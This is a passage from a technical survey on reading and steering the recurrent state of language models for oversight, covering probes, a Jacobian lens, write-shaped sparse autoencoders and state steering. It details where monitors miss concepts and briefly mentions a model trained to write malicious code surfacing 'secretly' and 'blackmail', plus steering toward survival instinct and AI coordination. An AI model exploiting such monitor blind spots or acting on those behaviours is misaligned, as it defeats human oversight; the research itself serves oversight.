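Researchers still disagree about how to describe the procedure as a whole. Bush and colleagues describe it as a search that evaluates and revises many partial plans in parallel. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent compares complete plans by their value, but they had low confidence in this conclusion. An overseer can read the plan without resolving this disagreement, but would need to know more about the procedure to predict what the agent does on unfamiliar levels.

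### Why these states were readable

A network doesn't seem to need recurrence for its plan to be decoded. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network without a recurrent state, which computes everything afresh at each move. A probe predicted its box moves with a score of 0.85, close to the 0.86 for the recurrent agent, though on easier levels. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of a plan in another non-recurrent network. With a recurrent state, the plan also persists and improves from one step to the next, so an observer can follow it.

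Bush and colleagues' agent was much easier to decode because its state is small. It has 12,288 numbers, counting both the memory cells and the outputs that each layer passes forward. A single head of a Qwen3.5 model has a larger state, and the full state of Mamba-2 2.7B is over 3,000 times as large. A person can look through the agent's 96 channels one at a time, but reading Mamba-2's state requires automatic tools.

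The layout of the Sokoban state mattered at least as much, because the researchers knew where to look. Bush and colleagues assumed that information about each square would be stored at the corresponding position in the state, and they acknowledge that this is unlikely to hold for every kind of agent. They also tried to predict from the same state which move the agent would make in a given number of steps. A probe with 10,240 weights, reading a whole layer at once, did only slightly better than one that read the raw board. The agent had stored its plan by square rather than by time step, so a researcher who had tried only the second test might have concluded that there was no plan.

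A language model's state has no board whose squares show where information is stored. Under the delta rule, the location of each write depends on the text, and one write can change a head's whole matrix. An LSTM gates each memory cell separately, which may make it more likely to store a feature such as sentiment in one cell, but none of these experiments tests that explanation.

How easily a state can be decoded also depends on the task. Sokoban has few concepts worth tracking, and each finished game provides the correct label for every square. Product reviews are more varied, but tone affects so much of their wording that tracking it is useful to a network. A general-purpose language model may need to represent almost anything, and a finished conversation doesn't provide a complete list of what the model's state should have contained, so an auditor has to think of a concept before training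 a probe for it.

Plans are also harder to decode from language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a decoder that uses attention to combine a model's activations from several tokens. It predicts the whole plan at once because a decoder that predicted one action at a time could have built part of the plan itself. This was much less of a concern in Sokoban because each probe had only 160 weights.

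A plan that a probe can decode may have no effect on what a language model writes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between detecting information about a plan with a probe and finding a site where replacing the activations changes the output. Such sites appeared only in models of particular sizes and designs, and strong probe results did not guarantee that a model had one.

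## Reading concepts from the state of a language model

The standard reading tools largely work on recurrent language models as well as on transformers. Paulo and colleagues tried several on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design. These tools read the residual stream, which transformers also have, so their success doesn't show whether anyone can read the recurrent state.

### Familiar tools on recurrent models

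One of the tools was the tuned lens, a linear map plus an offset, trained for each layer so that the layer's output predicts the same next token as the full model. Paulo and colleagues trained these lenses for three Mamba models and one RWKV model. At every layer the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. Mamba uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score output tokens, so in its early layers the lenses mostly return the token the model has just read.

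In a second experiment, more relevant to oversight, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and a similar transformer, BTLM-3B, on eleven kinds of question. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They then trained probes on easy questions in the Alice prompts and tested whether the probes could identify the correct answers to hard questions in the Bob prompts.

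The best method was difference-in-means, which scores an input by its position along the line from the average activations for false answers to the average for true ones. Its AUROC was 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for the transformer. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

That lead is too small to favour recurrent models. The extended version of the paper, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose's *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), scores each kind of question separately. Nearly all of the gap comes from one set of science questions, where the probe scored 0.91 on Mamba and 0.67 on the transformer. Without that set, the averages are 0.77 and 0.76. On questions about squaring numbers, the probe did little better than guessing for either model, although both models usually got them right in Alice's prompts.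 The published results also contain a much larger gap for another type of probe, 0.76 for Mamba against 0.52 for the transformer. The 0.52 looks like a misprint, since the transformer's separate scores for that probe average 0.71.

Paulo and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's prompts without checking any answers. They recorded the probes' outputs at all layers on easy Alice questions and flagged prompts whose outputs fell far outside the usual range. The method worked slightly less well on Mamba, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.85.

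None of these probes took the recurrent state as input, and Paulo and colleagues left that to future work. Unlike a probe, a lens can also reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. The lens is meant to find words that a model's internal numbers make it more likely to produce, now or later in the text, even if it never produces them.

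To build the lens for one layer, they calculate how a small change to each number in the residual stream at one token would change the final layer's numbers at that token and all later ones. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian. They average the Jacobians over many token positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, they multiply it by the average Jacobian and apply the model's usual final step, as the logit lens does. Averaging removes effects specific to one context and keeps the activation's general tendency to lead the model to produce a word.

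The tuned lens is less useful for this purpose because it is trained to predict the model's final answer. On one question with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers of a Claude model. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards and mostly skipped the earlier steps. The logit lens did show "Mars", but it gave meaningless fragments below layer 58.

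An overseer would want to see intermediate steps like these. In a model that other researchers had trained to write malicious code, Gurnee and colleagues found the words "secretly" and "trick" in the lens. The lens is limited to single tokens, so "blackmail" appeared as the fragments "black" and "ext".

### Fitting the lens to a recurrent state

To fit the lens to Mamba's states, Wang and Reid had to account for two routes by which a change to a layer's state can reach the output. The change affects what the layer reads out at the current token, and it also affects the states that the layer passes to later tokens. Let $Z$ be the sum of the final layer's vectors over all the tokens that count towards the fit. With $y_t$, $C_t$ and $A_t$ as in the general recurrence equation, the two derivatives are

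$$r_t = \frac{\partial Z}{\partial y_t}\, C_t, \qquad g_t = r_t + g_{t+1} A_{t+1}$$

The readout-only lens averages $r_t$, which covers the first route, while the full-path lens averages $g_t$, which covers both. Wang and Reid compute $g_t$ by working backwards from the last token.

Suppose the state is a single number, and raising it by 1 adds 1 to the output at the current token. The readout-only derivative is then 1. If the gate is 0.5 at every step, the same change also adds 0.5 at the next token, 0.25 at the one after, and so on, so the full-path derivative approaches 2. With a gate of 0.9, it approaches 10. The full-path lens therefore gives more weight to parts of the state that fade slowly and so carry information furthest.

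Wang and Reid fitted both versions on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut to at most 128 tokens, and left out the first 16 positions and the last. The derivatives they averaged span at most 110 tokens, so the fit provides no direct evidence about effects that appear thousands of tokens later. The procedure uses no labelled concepts.

The state lens and the ordinary residual lens both map their readings into the final layer's coordinates, so Wang and Reid could add the two. They tried a plain sum and a normalised sum, which first scales each reading to length one so that neither dominates.

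As a control, they also shuffled the numbers in the state in a fixed way before applying the lens. The shuffled state has the same values, but each is now in the wrong position for the lens. If the lens favoured certain words whatever the state contained, it would do about as well on the shuffled state as on the real one.

### How much the state lens recovers

Wang and Reid tested the lenses on 551 prompts from Gurnee and colleagues, divided into six sets. For each prompt, the model should compute at least one known intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the expected answer. In the multihop set, the model must identify one thing before it can look up another. The other sets cover translation, arithmetic with several operations, poetry, word association and correcting typing errors.

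For each intermediate concept, Wang and Reid took its best rank in the lens across all layers. The score is 1 if the concept always ranks first, about 0.5 if it always ranks tenth, and 0 if it never reaches the top 100. It measures only whether the lens finds the concept, not whether the model answers correctly. These are the results for Mamba-2 2.7B, with the full-path lens for the state:

| Task | Residual stream, Jacobian lens | Residual stream, better of logit and tuned lens | State | Normalised sum of residual and state | Shuffled state |
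|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.475 | 0.441 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.036 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.292 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The state lens did better than every residual-stream lens on all six tasks, and the shuffled state did badly on all of them. This is good evidence that a language model's state contains readable concepts in a consistent layout, even though the state mixes many writes together.

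The size of the state's advantage over the residual stream depends on the lens used for the residual stream. On order of operations, the Jacobian lens scores 0.795 on Mamba-2's state and 0.460 on its residual stream, a lead of 0.335 for the state. But the Jacobian lens works poorly on the residual stream for that task. The tuned lens scores 0.666 there, which cuts the state's lead to 0.129. On poetry, the state scores only 0.101, and the shuffled state scores about half of that.

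The typo result may be weak evidence about memory. Wang and Reid read the state just after the current token has updated it. When they read it just before the update instead, the general pattern held for every task except typo correction, where the correction enters the state only when the current token updates it. The lead of 0.706 over 0.303 therefore partly reflects what the layers have just computed, and a monitor could not have found the correction one token earlier.

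Adding the residual reading to the state reading helped on every task except association. Most of the combined reading's improvement over the residual stream alone comes from the state's contents, except on poetry, where adding a shuffled state raised the score from 0.029 to 0.092 and adding the real state raised it to 0.114. On the other tasks, the shuffled state produced at most about a third of the real state's gain.

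The pattern is weaker in other models. Mamba-3 comes in two versions, which differ in how they write information to the state and read it out.

| Model | Tasks on which the best state lens beat the residual Jacobian lens | Tasks on which the plain sum beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B, single-input version | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
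| Mamba-3 1.5B, multiple-input version | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The middle column slightly favors the state, because Wang and Reid used whichever version of the state lens scored highest on each task. They also counted any lead as a win, however small. In the hybrid Nemotron 3.5, the plain sum beat the residual lens on four of six tasks.

In the Mamba models, the layer where concepts from the multihop, multilingual and arithmetic prompts were easiest to read came earlier in the state than in the residual stream. This difference in depth doesn't fully explain the state's advantage. When Wang and Reid restricted both lenses to the middle half of Mamba-2's layers, reading from the state still worked better on all six tasks.

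Wang and Reid also fitted the residual lens to a transformer, Pythia 2.8B, with the same recipe. Pythia's residual stream scored higher than Mamba-2's on three tasks and lower on three, so neither residual stream was more readable overall. Mamba-2's state alone scored higher than Pythia's residual stream on all six tasks, with 0.557 against 0.470 on multihop and 0.795 against 0.736 on order of operations. An investigator who reads both models at a single token will probably find more in Mamba-2.

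That advantage shrinks if the investigator can read the transformer at every token. The investigator can then still find a concept that was readable in the residual stream earlier in the text, and a monitor can record it when it appears. Wang and Reid also did not read Pythia's KV cache.

The scores measure whether a known concept ranks highly at any layer, but not how many irrelevant words rank above it. In practice, an auditor who looks at the top five words in each of Mamba-2's 63 lensed layers has up to 315 entries to consider at every token. Spotting "Seattle" among them is much harder for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for than for one who expects it.

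A smaller lens might reduce the amount of reading, but restricting it to the most sensitive output directions loses much of what it can read. Wang and Reid looked for output directions to which the residual and state lenses both respond strongly. In Mamba-2, 16 such directions out of 2,560 account for about 66 per cent of the state lens's total sensitivity. Yet a joint readout restricted to the 16 lost a median of 66 per cent of its score across tasks and three models. Removing only those 16 usually made little difference. Most of the readable concepts lie in directions to which the model's output is less sensitive overall.

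### Following a concept through a sentence

Scores from a single token don't show whether the state holds a concept over time. Wang and Reid followed a few concepts through whole prompts. In one, Mamba-2 has to complete the sentence "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". The Space Needle is in Seattle, which the sentence doesn't mention, and the correct answer is Canada.

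Both lenses detect Seattle at the end of the word "Needle". From there to the end of the prompt, the state lens in layer 28 ranks Seattle first at every token. But in the residual stream, Seattle drops out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processes "its northern border". It returns to first place at the final token, and Mamba-2 answers correctly.

The example fits the idea that the state carries information across tokens while the residual stream is used for computation at each token. An overseer who looked only at the residual stream during "its northern border" would have found no sign of the city, though it was still present in the state. However, the question depends on Washington, and a model could infer Washington from the Space Needle without first identifying Seattle, so the city may have stayed readable without contributing to the answer.

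A question about emeralds gives the opposite result. Emerald is the birthstone for May, and Mamba-2 correctly gives the number of the month, 5. "May" becomes prominent in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but does not enter the state lens's top 100 at any layer or token. Perhaps the model computes the month only when the answer requires it, so the state never has to carry it. Or the state might hold the month in a form that the lens can't translate into a word. Either way, someone who monitored only the state with this lens would have missed the step that was visible in the residual stream.

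Wang and Reid chose these prompts as illustrations and don't report how often concepts behave like Seattle or like May. A monitor for a recurrent model needs to read the state in addition to what monitors already read.

### Counting words from a list

A test with word lists gives a broader measure of what stays readable. Wang and Reid gave each model ten 80-word lists of countries, first names, surnames and cities, and did not ask it to recall anything. At each comma, they counted how many of the words so far appeared in the state lens's top five at any layer. They averaged these counts over the last quarter of each list.

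For one list, the lens on Mamba-3 found 6 words after the first 20, 6 after 40, 5 after 60 and 9 after all 80. The number can exceed five because different layers may show different words. The averages for all the models were:

| Model | Parameters | What the lens read | Words readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 2.8 billion | State | 7.5 |
| Mamba-2 | 2.7 billion | State | 6.7 |
| Mamba-3 | 1.5 billion | State | 5.9 |
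| Nemotron 3.5 (hybrid) | 30 billion | State | 3.1 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | Residual stream | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.6 | 27 billion | Residual stream | 0.7 |

The most reliable comparison is between the state and the residual stream of the same recurrent model. The residual stream shows far fewer of the earlier words (0.8 in Mamba-1, 0.5 in Mamba-2, 1.0 in Mamba-3 and 1.6 in Nemotron) than the state does, so a tool that reads the residual stream would mostly miss the earlier content that the state reveals.

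Wang and Reid also point out that all four state counts exceed the counts for Pythia and Qwen3.6, the two models they use as transformer references. This is weak evidence about which design is easier to read, because the lens read the memory that carries words forward in the recurrent models but ignored the transformer references' KV cache, reading only their residual stream at the current token. Pythia's residual stream shows more earlier words than the residual stream of any of the recurrent models.

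Reading Pythia's cache would probably reverse the result. In the first layer of a transformer like Pythia, the cached value for a token depends only on which token it is. An investigator could compute the value for every token in the vocabulary, compare the cache with that list and identify all 80 words in order, whereas the lens finds seven. However, this would recover only the input, not what the model had inferred from it.

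Qwen3.6 is a hybrid model. Its model card lists 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers, the same three-to-one pattern as Qwen3.5. Its score of 0.7 leaves out the 48 recurrent states as well as the cache. The score comes from an earlier study, Wang and Reid's *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), and they did not repeat the measurement for the later comparison. Qwen3.6 is also about ten times the size of the Mamba models and was trained differently.

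The counts also depend heavily on how many layers the lens covers. Wang and Reid found 0.3 words when they read only some of Mamba-1's layers and 7.5 when they read 63. For Mamba-2, going from 23 layers to 63 raised the count from 3.1 to 6.7. The counts for Mamba-3 and Nemotron come from only 23 layers each, so their lower values don't show that their states hold less. Qwen3.6's count covers only a band of 25 layers in the middle of the model.

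The result also depends on the counting method. Wang and Reid rebuilt the state lens's output from up to 25 vocabulary directions, instead of checking the top five, and counted the list words among them. This gave 18.7 words for Mamba-1 and 18.6 for Mamba-2. A similar method raised Qwen3.6's count from 0.7 to 2.0, and a stricter cut-off lowered it to 0.1. In the original study, Gurnee and colleagues put the number at about 25, using a lens on a transformer's residual stream.

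In their earlier study, Wang and Reid call such counts "facts about the instruments' reach, not the models' memory". They found that two looped transformers, which pass each token through the same layers several times, scored 2.4 and 1.8 despite being about a tenth of Qwen3.6's size. The ranking followed how easily each model's internal numbers translate into words. They also warn that the lens can't distinguish a word the model has lost from one it holds but isn't currently using, so the 73 or so words the lens fails to find in Mamba-2 may still be in the model's state.

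## Decomposing what each token writes into the state

The Jacobian lens can only describe a state in single vocabulary words. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limit by learning its own dictionary, and researchers work out what each entry represents from the passages where it is active. This could give overseers a stable list of what a state can contain, which a monitor could check at every token.

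### Why an ordinary dictionary does not fit

In the standard method, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), each dictionary item is a vector of the same length as the activation. Researchers have trained such dictionaries on vectors from models with recurrent layers. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) uses the 768-number residual stream of a small Mamba model, and Alibaba Cloud describes a set of autoencoders for the hidden layers of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Items like these can't represent part of a recurrent state because they have the wrong shape. In a Qwen3.5 head, for example, the state is a 128 × 128 matrix, and each token's write is also a matrix.

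The obvious workaround is to lay the matrix out as one vector of 16,384 numbers, but a dictionary of 2,048 items then needs about 67 million parameters for a single head. The items are also too flexible. Each can be any 128 × 128 matrix, including a blend of up to 128 writes, whereas a Gated DeltaNet layer only writes the outer product of one key and one value. Every row of an outer product is a multiple of the same vector. In the Monday and Friday example with overlapping keys, the two rows of the final state point in different directions, so no single write could have produced that state.

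### Items shaped like a write

Young's WriteSAE, released in May 2026, restricts every item to the form $w_i v_i^{\top}$, where $w_i$ takes the place of a key and $v_i$ that of a value, so each item has 256 numbers instead of 16,384. Young trained a separate dictionary of 2,048 items for each head studied, mostly in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, using about five million states per head from web text.

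During training, the autoencoder scores how strongly each item is present in a state, then adds up the 32 highest-scoring items, weighted by their scores. Training adjusts the items to reduce the squared difference between this sum and the real state. An extra loss term trains inactive items to rebuild part of what the active items missed, and the procedure periodically resets items that remain inactive.

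The items have the shape of a write, but the training target is the whole state, and the objective doesn't require an item to match any write the model makes.

The restriction also raised the reconstruction error compared with unrestricted items, by 8 per cent in layer 1, 4 per cent in layer 9 and 75 per cent in layer 17. The layer 9 items Young describes include one that is active on proper nouns, one on delimiters and one on stretches of factual text.

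### Swapping a write for its item

To test whether the model uses the items, Young picked positions where an item was active and replaced the head's write with that item at its measured strength. In comparison runs, Young either removed the write without replacing it or replaced it with a random outer product of the same size. Young then measured how far each edit moved the model's next-token probabilities from the original ones, using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

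Replacing the write with the item did less damage than deleting the write at 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions, drawn from three layers of the 0.8-billion-parameter model. The average was 89.8 per cent over 87 separate items and 89.3 per cent over the 15 heads of layer 9 with usable data, so neither a few frequent items nor a lucky choice of head explains the result. Deletion did less damage mostly where the write had little effect.

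Young repeated the test on Mamba-2-370M with items built to match that model's write rule. The item gave a lower divergence than deletion at 88.1 per cent of 2,500 positions. The median divergence was 0.97 for the item, 1.62 for deletion and 2.32 for a random item.

Inserting the item works better than deleting the write, but it still loses much of what the write did. In head 4 of layer 9, Young's main test case, deleting a write typically changed the model's most likely next token at 63 to 70 per cent of positions, while inserting the item changed it at 40 to 42 per cent.

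An item can also pass the test without resembling the write it replaces. Young measured resemblance as a cosine, which is 1 for two matrices pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Items with a negative cosine beat deletion at 91.5 per cent of positions, and items with a cosine above 0.3 did so at 92.7 per cent. A cruder method did equally well. Young trained an ordinary dictionary on the flattened state, took the strongest outer product in its reconstruction, and inserted that. On the same positions in the main head, this method scored 91.36 per cent, against 91.25 for WriteSAE. The matching shape did help in Mamba-2, where WriteSAE scored 82.9 per cent against 76.3 in an earlier run.

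*Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) suggests one way this could happen. In hybrid models, most of a recurrent state's energy (the sum of its squared numbers) lies in a single outer product per head, along a direction that follows the head's average value vector and does not depend on the prompt. The published example comes from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but if Young's Qwen3.5 model behaves the same way, its writes will tend to contain some of this constant component. A replacement that restored only that component might then beat both deletion and a random matrix while containing no information about the current token. Inserting the head's average write would be a stricter comparison.

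### Predicting what an edit will do

Young's formula predicts how an edit to the state changes a word's score. If someone adds the item $w v^{\top}$ with strength $\varepsilon$ at one token, the change in the score at a later token is

$$\Delta \text{score} \approx \varepsilon \cdot G \cdot (w \cdot q) \cdot (v \cdot u)$$

$G$ is the fraction of the edit that survives until the later token. In the simplest case, it is the product of the gates in between. The factor $w \cdot q$ measures how well the item's key part matches the query that the later token uses to read the state. If they don't match, the edit stays in the state but has no effect at that token. The factor $v \cdot u$ measures how well what the head reads out matches $u$, the direction that raises the score of the word in question.

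The derivation compares two runs on the same text, one with the edit and one without. Later writes are the same in both runs, so subtracting one state from the other cancels them and leaves only the edit. Each later token multiplies the edit by $\alpha (I - \beta k k^{\top})$, the fading and erasing part of the delta rule. If the later keys barely overlap with $w$, the erasing removes almost nothing, and how much of the edit survives depends almost entirely on the gates $\alpha$.

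The formula depends mainly on that overlap being small. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) notes that in Qwen3.5 the erasing step cannot enlarge what is stored, so the product of the gates is an upper limit on how much survives. The formula also assumes that the layers above respond in proportion to the edit and don't turn $v$ towards other words.

Take some made-up numbers. An edit has strength 2, and the model reads it 50 tokens later with a gate of 0.99 throughout, so $G$ is 0.605. The match with the query is 0.5 and the match with the word "Friday" is 1.5:

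$$2 \times 0.605 \times 0.5 \times 1.5 \approx 0.91$$

A rise of 0.91 makes "Friday" about two and a half times as likely relative to words whose scores haven't changed. The score of a word with a match of −0.5 would fall by 0.30.

Suppose one of those 50 tokens writes at full strength under a key that overlaps $w$ by 0.6 and the query by 0.5. Its erasing step subtracts 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from the match with the query, leaving 0.2. The true change within the layer is then about 0.36, while the simple formula still gives 0.91.

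### How good the predictions are

Young tested the formula on 50 items at four strengths, with 500 prompts for each combination. The formula accounted for a median of 98 per cent of the variation in the measured changes (R-squared of 0.98), and at least 95 per cent for every combination.

Young fitted the scale factor $G$ to the measured changes, though, rather than calculating it from the gates alone, so it absorbed whatever the higher layers did to the signal. The 0.98 is therefore better evidence that the formula has the right form than that an overseer could use it to predict the effect of a new edit. The formula also fits well only for the words whose scores changed most. For the 50th-ranked word, R-squared was about 0.05.

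In another experiment, which comes closer to a real forecast, Young worked out which value direction should raise a chosen word's score, wrote it into the state at one position, and measured the change. Over 2,000 trials, the score moved in the predicted direction 84.6 per cent of the time. But the predicted and measured sizes had a correlation of only 0.16, and R-squared was −0.06, slightly worse than guessing the average change every time. The formula therefore usually predicts whether an edit makes a word more likely, but it predicts the size of the change poorly.

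### Making the model produce a chosen word

A single write seldom changed the text the model generated next, so Young wrote the chosen direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own write. The model then generated 20 tokens, always picking the most likely one. In 300 trials with target words that the unedited model ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the target word rose from 33.3 to 100 per cent.

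The edit has a narrow working range. At half that size, the success rate was 66.7 per cent, and at double the size it fell again because the oversized write disrupted the rest of the text. Young also tried three groups of words that did not fit the context and started far lower in the ranking, mostly below 10,000th place. The edits moved them up by thousands of places, but none appeared in any continuation. Over all four groups, the success rate rose from 8.3 to 25.0 per cent. The 300 trials may also contain far fewer than 300 independent cases. They come from 30 prompts and eight target words spread over the four groups, and the rates for the successful group are all exact thirds.

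These edits use the formula to choose a direction and don't rely on the learned items. Edits that used the items had weaker effects. One item seemed to promote the token "space". When Young deleted the head's write at 150 positions where this item was active, the token's probability fell by a median of 11 per cent. The drop was statistically clear, but the model was never going to choose this token, whose median rank before the edit was 68,485th. Adding the item at 150 other positions had no significant effect, even at four times its usual strength.

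In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, Young also amplified the items that were most active at the ends of sentences. Over 40 prompts, the average number of line breaks in 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2. Amplifying a random item left the count slightly above normal, so the effect was specific to the chosen items. But someone who knew only that these items mark sentence endings might well have expected more line breaks. The same procedure with proper-noun items in another layer had no measurable effect on capitalised words.

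### Larger models and other designs

Most of the good results come from one small model. Young also trained dictionaries for single heads in two larger Qwen3.5 models, and counted a dictionary item as aligned with the model's own writes if their cosine similarity was at least 0.05.

| Qwen3.5 model | Active items, out of 2,048 | Aligned items | Median cosine of aligned items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 316 | 222 | 0.262 |
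| 4 billion | 243 | 220 | 0.152 |
| 27 billion | 220 | 147 | 0.085 |

Two unrelated 128 × 128 matrices typically have a cosine of about 0.008, positive or negative, so even 0.085 is well above chance. But the resemblance is weak, and it is weaker in larger models.

The replacement test failed in the 4-billion-parameter model, where dictionary items beat deletion at 48 per cent of 600 positions, no better than chance. More training on the same objective probably wouldn't fix this, because this model's dictionary already rebuilt states more accurately than the smaller model's. Young concludes that rebuilding the state and matching individual writes become separate goals in larger models, and proposes a training objective that directly rewards matching the writes. The constant component would make this problem worse, since a dictionary can rebuild most of a state's energy by capturing a part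 that carries no information about the text.

In a version of DeltaNet without a gate, the items did well on one of the two goals and poorly on the other. Its six aligned items had a median cosine of 0.997 with the model's writes, but items beat deletion at only 48.3 per cent of positions. With no gate to fade old contents, the state reflects the accumulated history far more than the latest write, and the items matched the average direction of many writes.

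The formula also fails in other models, with an R-squared of −0.05 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and −0.07 in Mamba-2. The edits that made the small Qwen model produce chosen words had no effect in Mamba-2 over 3,600 trials, although the replacement test had worked there. In the RWKV-7 head that Young tested, items beat deletion only 45.3 per cent of the time.

### Whether the items could form a catalogue

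An overseer's catalogue would need items that stay the same when someone retrains the dictionary. Young trained dictionaries from three random seeds, and under 1 per cent of items in one dictionary had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The overall division into aligned and unaligned items did recur, with counts that varied by 4 to 12 per cent. That division is useful for describing a layer in general, but it doesn't give a monitor a particular item to watch for.

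Ordinary sparse autoencoders have the same problem in a milder form. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained with two different seeds shared 42 per cent of their features in Pythia-160M and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B. They counted features as shared at a cosine of 0.7, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Young's. The cosine between two outer products is the cosine of their key parts times the cosine of their value parts, so reaching 0.9 requires both parts to match at about 0.95. A looser threshold would give Young's dictionaries a higher score, but the published figure doesn't show how much higher.

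Some of the instability may come from a shortage of data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of text with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With one common type of autoencoder, 28.9 per cent of items closely matched the reference after 50 million tokens, but only 2.2 per cent did after 5 million, which is about the amount Young used per head. The dictionaries trained on less text rebuilt activations nearly as well as the reference, so an overseer can't infer from accurate reconstruction that the items are reproducible.

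Two papers offer partial remedies for ordinary dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2. Items that almost never recurred individually still occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, and had little effect on the model's predictions. A new dictionary built from the items that recurred most often was more stable, with almost no loss of accuracy. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that statistics from a single run can predict which items will recur, with an AUROC of 0.869. If these methods carry over to matrix-shaped items, they could make a catalogue more repeatable, but they wouldn't recover contents that no dictionary represents.

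An overseer also can't take the number of items in use as a measure of how many kinds of content a head stores, because that number depends heavily on how WriteSAE is trained. In Young's main head, 1,732 of the 2,048 items were never used, leaving 316. The ordinary autoencoders that *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares on Pythia-160M, also with about 32 items active at a time, had at most one unused item on average. With one type of encoder, the unused share ranged from 32 to 93 per cent across Young's experiments. Another way of enforcing sparsity left only 16 items unused, but about 1,142 were then active at once, far too many for a person to read.

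Covering a whole model would also take a lot of work. Each head needs its own dictionary, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model has 768 recurrent heads. At 2,048 items per dictionary, that makes nearly 1.6 million items to train and label, not counting the KV cache.

An overseer could still get some use from a single dictionary by freezing it along with the model. Its items would then keep the same definitions across conversations, and a monitor could raise an alarm when a particular item became active. It is much less safe to infer from the lack of an alarm that a pattern is absent, because a single dictionary will miss patterns that another training run would have captured. Paulo and Belrose found that even with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the items in a dictionary appeared in none of the others, and some of those had clear meanings.

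## Steering a model through its state

An overseer who finds an unwanted concept in a model's state may want to change it. A concept is readable if a tool can find it in the state, and steerable if editing it changes what the model writes. An overseer usually also needs the edit to change the output in the intended way. For example, if someone replaces Einstein with Newton in the state, a model asked for the scientist's first name should answer "Isaac". Edits to recurrent models have often changed the output, but seldom in the intended way.

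### Edits that persist

Researchers usually steer a transformer by adding a vector to its residual stream. Each token has its own residual stream, so they add the vector at every token. A recurrent layer carries its state forward, so a single edit to the state can affect many later tokens. The gates shrink the edit over time, as they do any other write, and in a delta-rule layer, later writes under similar keys can erase it.

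This fading is a problem for anyone who wants a steady effect. One way to adapt a recurrent model to a task is to train only its starting state. *State-offset Tuning* (2025) points out that the factor multiplying the change to the starting state tends to shrink over time, so the change affects early tokens more than late ones. Its alternative adds a learned vector each time the layer reads the state, without storing the vector in the state. *S0 Tuning* (2026) compares the two approaches on models with Gated DeltaNet layers. The trained starting state adds no overhead while the model runs, but the vector added at every step gave higher accuracy, with a gain of 27.1 percentage points.

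If the layer does store an edit, repeating it at every token makes it accumulate. With a gate of 0.9, the edit builds up to 10 times its original size, and with a gate of 0.99, to 100 times. A state edit and a residual edit of the same nominal strength can therefore differ greatly in actual strength.

Transformers also allow edits that persist. The method in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the stored keys and values at one token position after the model has read the prompt, and makes no further changes during generation. Later tokens attend to the altered entry, and no gate weakens it, though they may come to give it less weight. So persistent edits alone don't make a recurrent model easier to steer than a transformer.

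### Steering vectors from contrasting prompts

To test their hypothesis that a compressed state makes steering easier, Paulo and colleagues used a method called contrastive activation addition. It starts from pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question with different answers. One question, for example, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One prompt in the pair ends with the answer letter that shows the behaviour under study, and the other ends with the opposite letter. The steering vector is the difference between the model's average internal numbers at those two letters:

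$$\text{steering vector} = \text{mean}(s \mid \text{behaviour}) - \text{mean}(s \mid \text{opposite})$$

Here $s$ can be one layer's residual stream or its recurrent state. The researchers multiply the vector by a chosen strength, usually between −3 and 3, and add it while the model runs. They tested seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, preference for short-term reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal.

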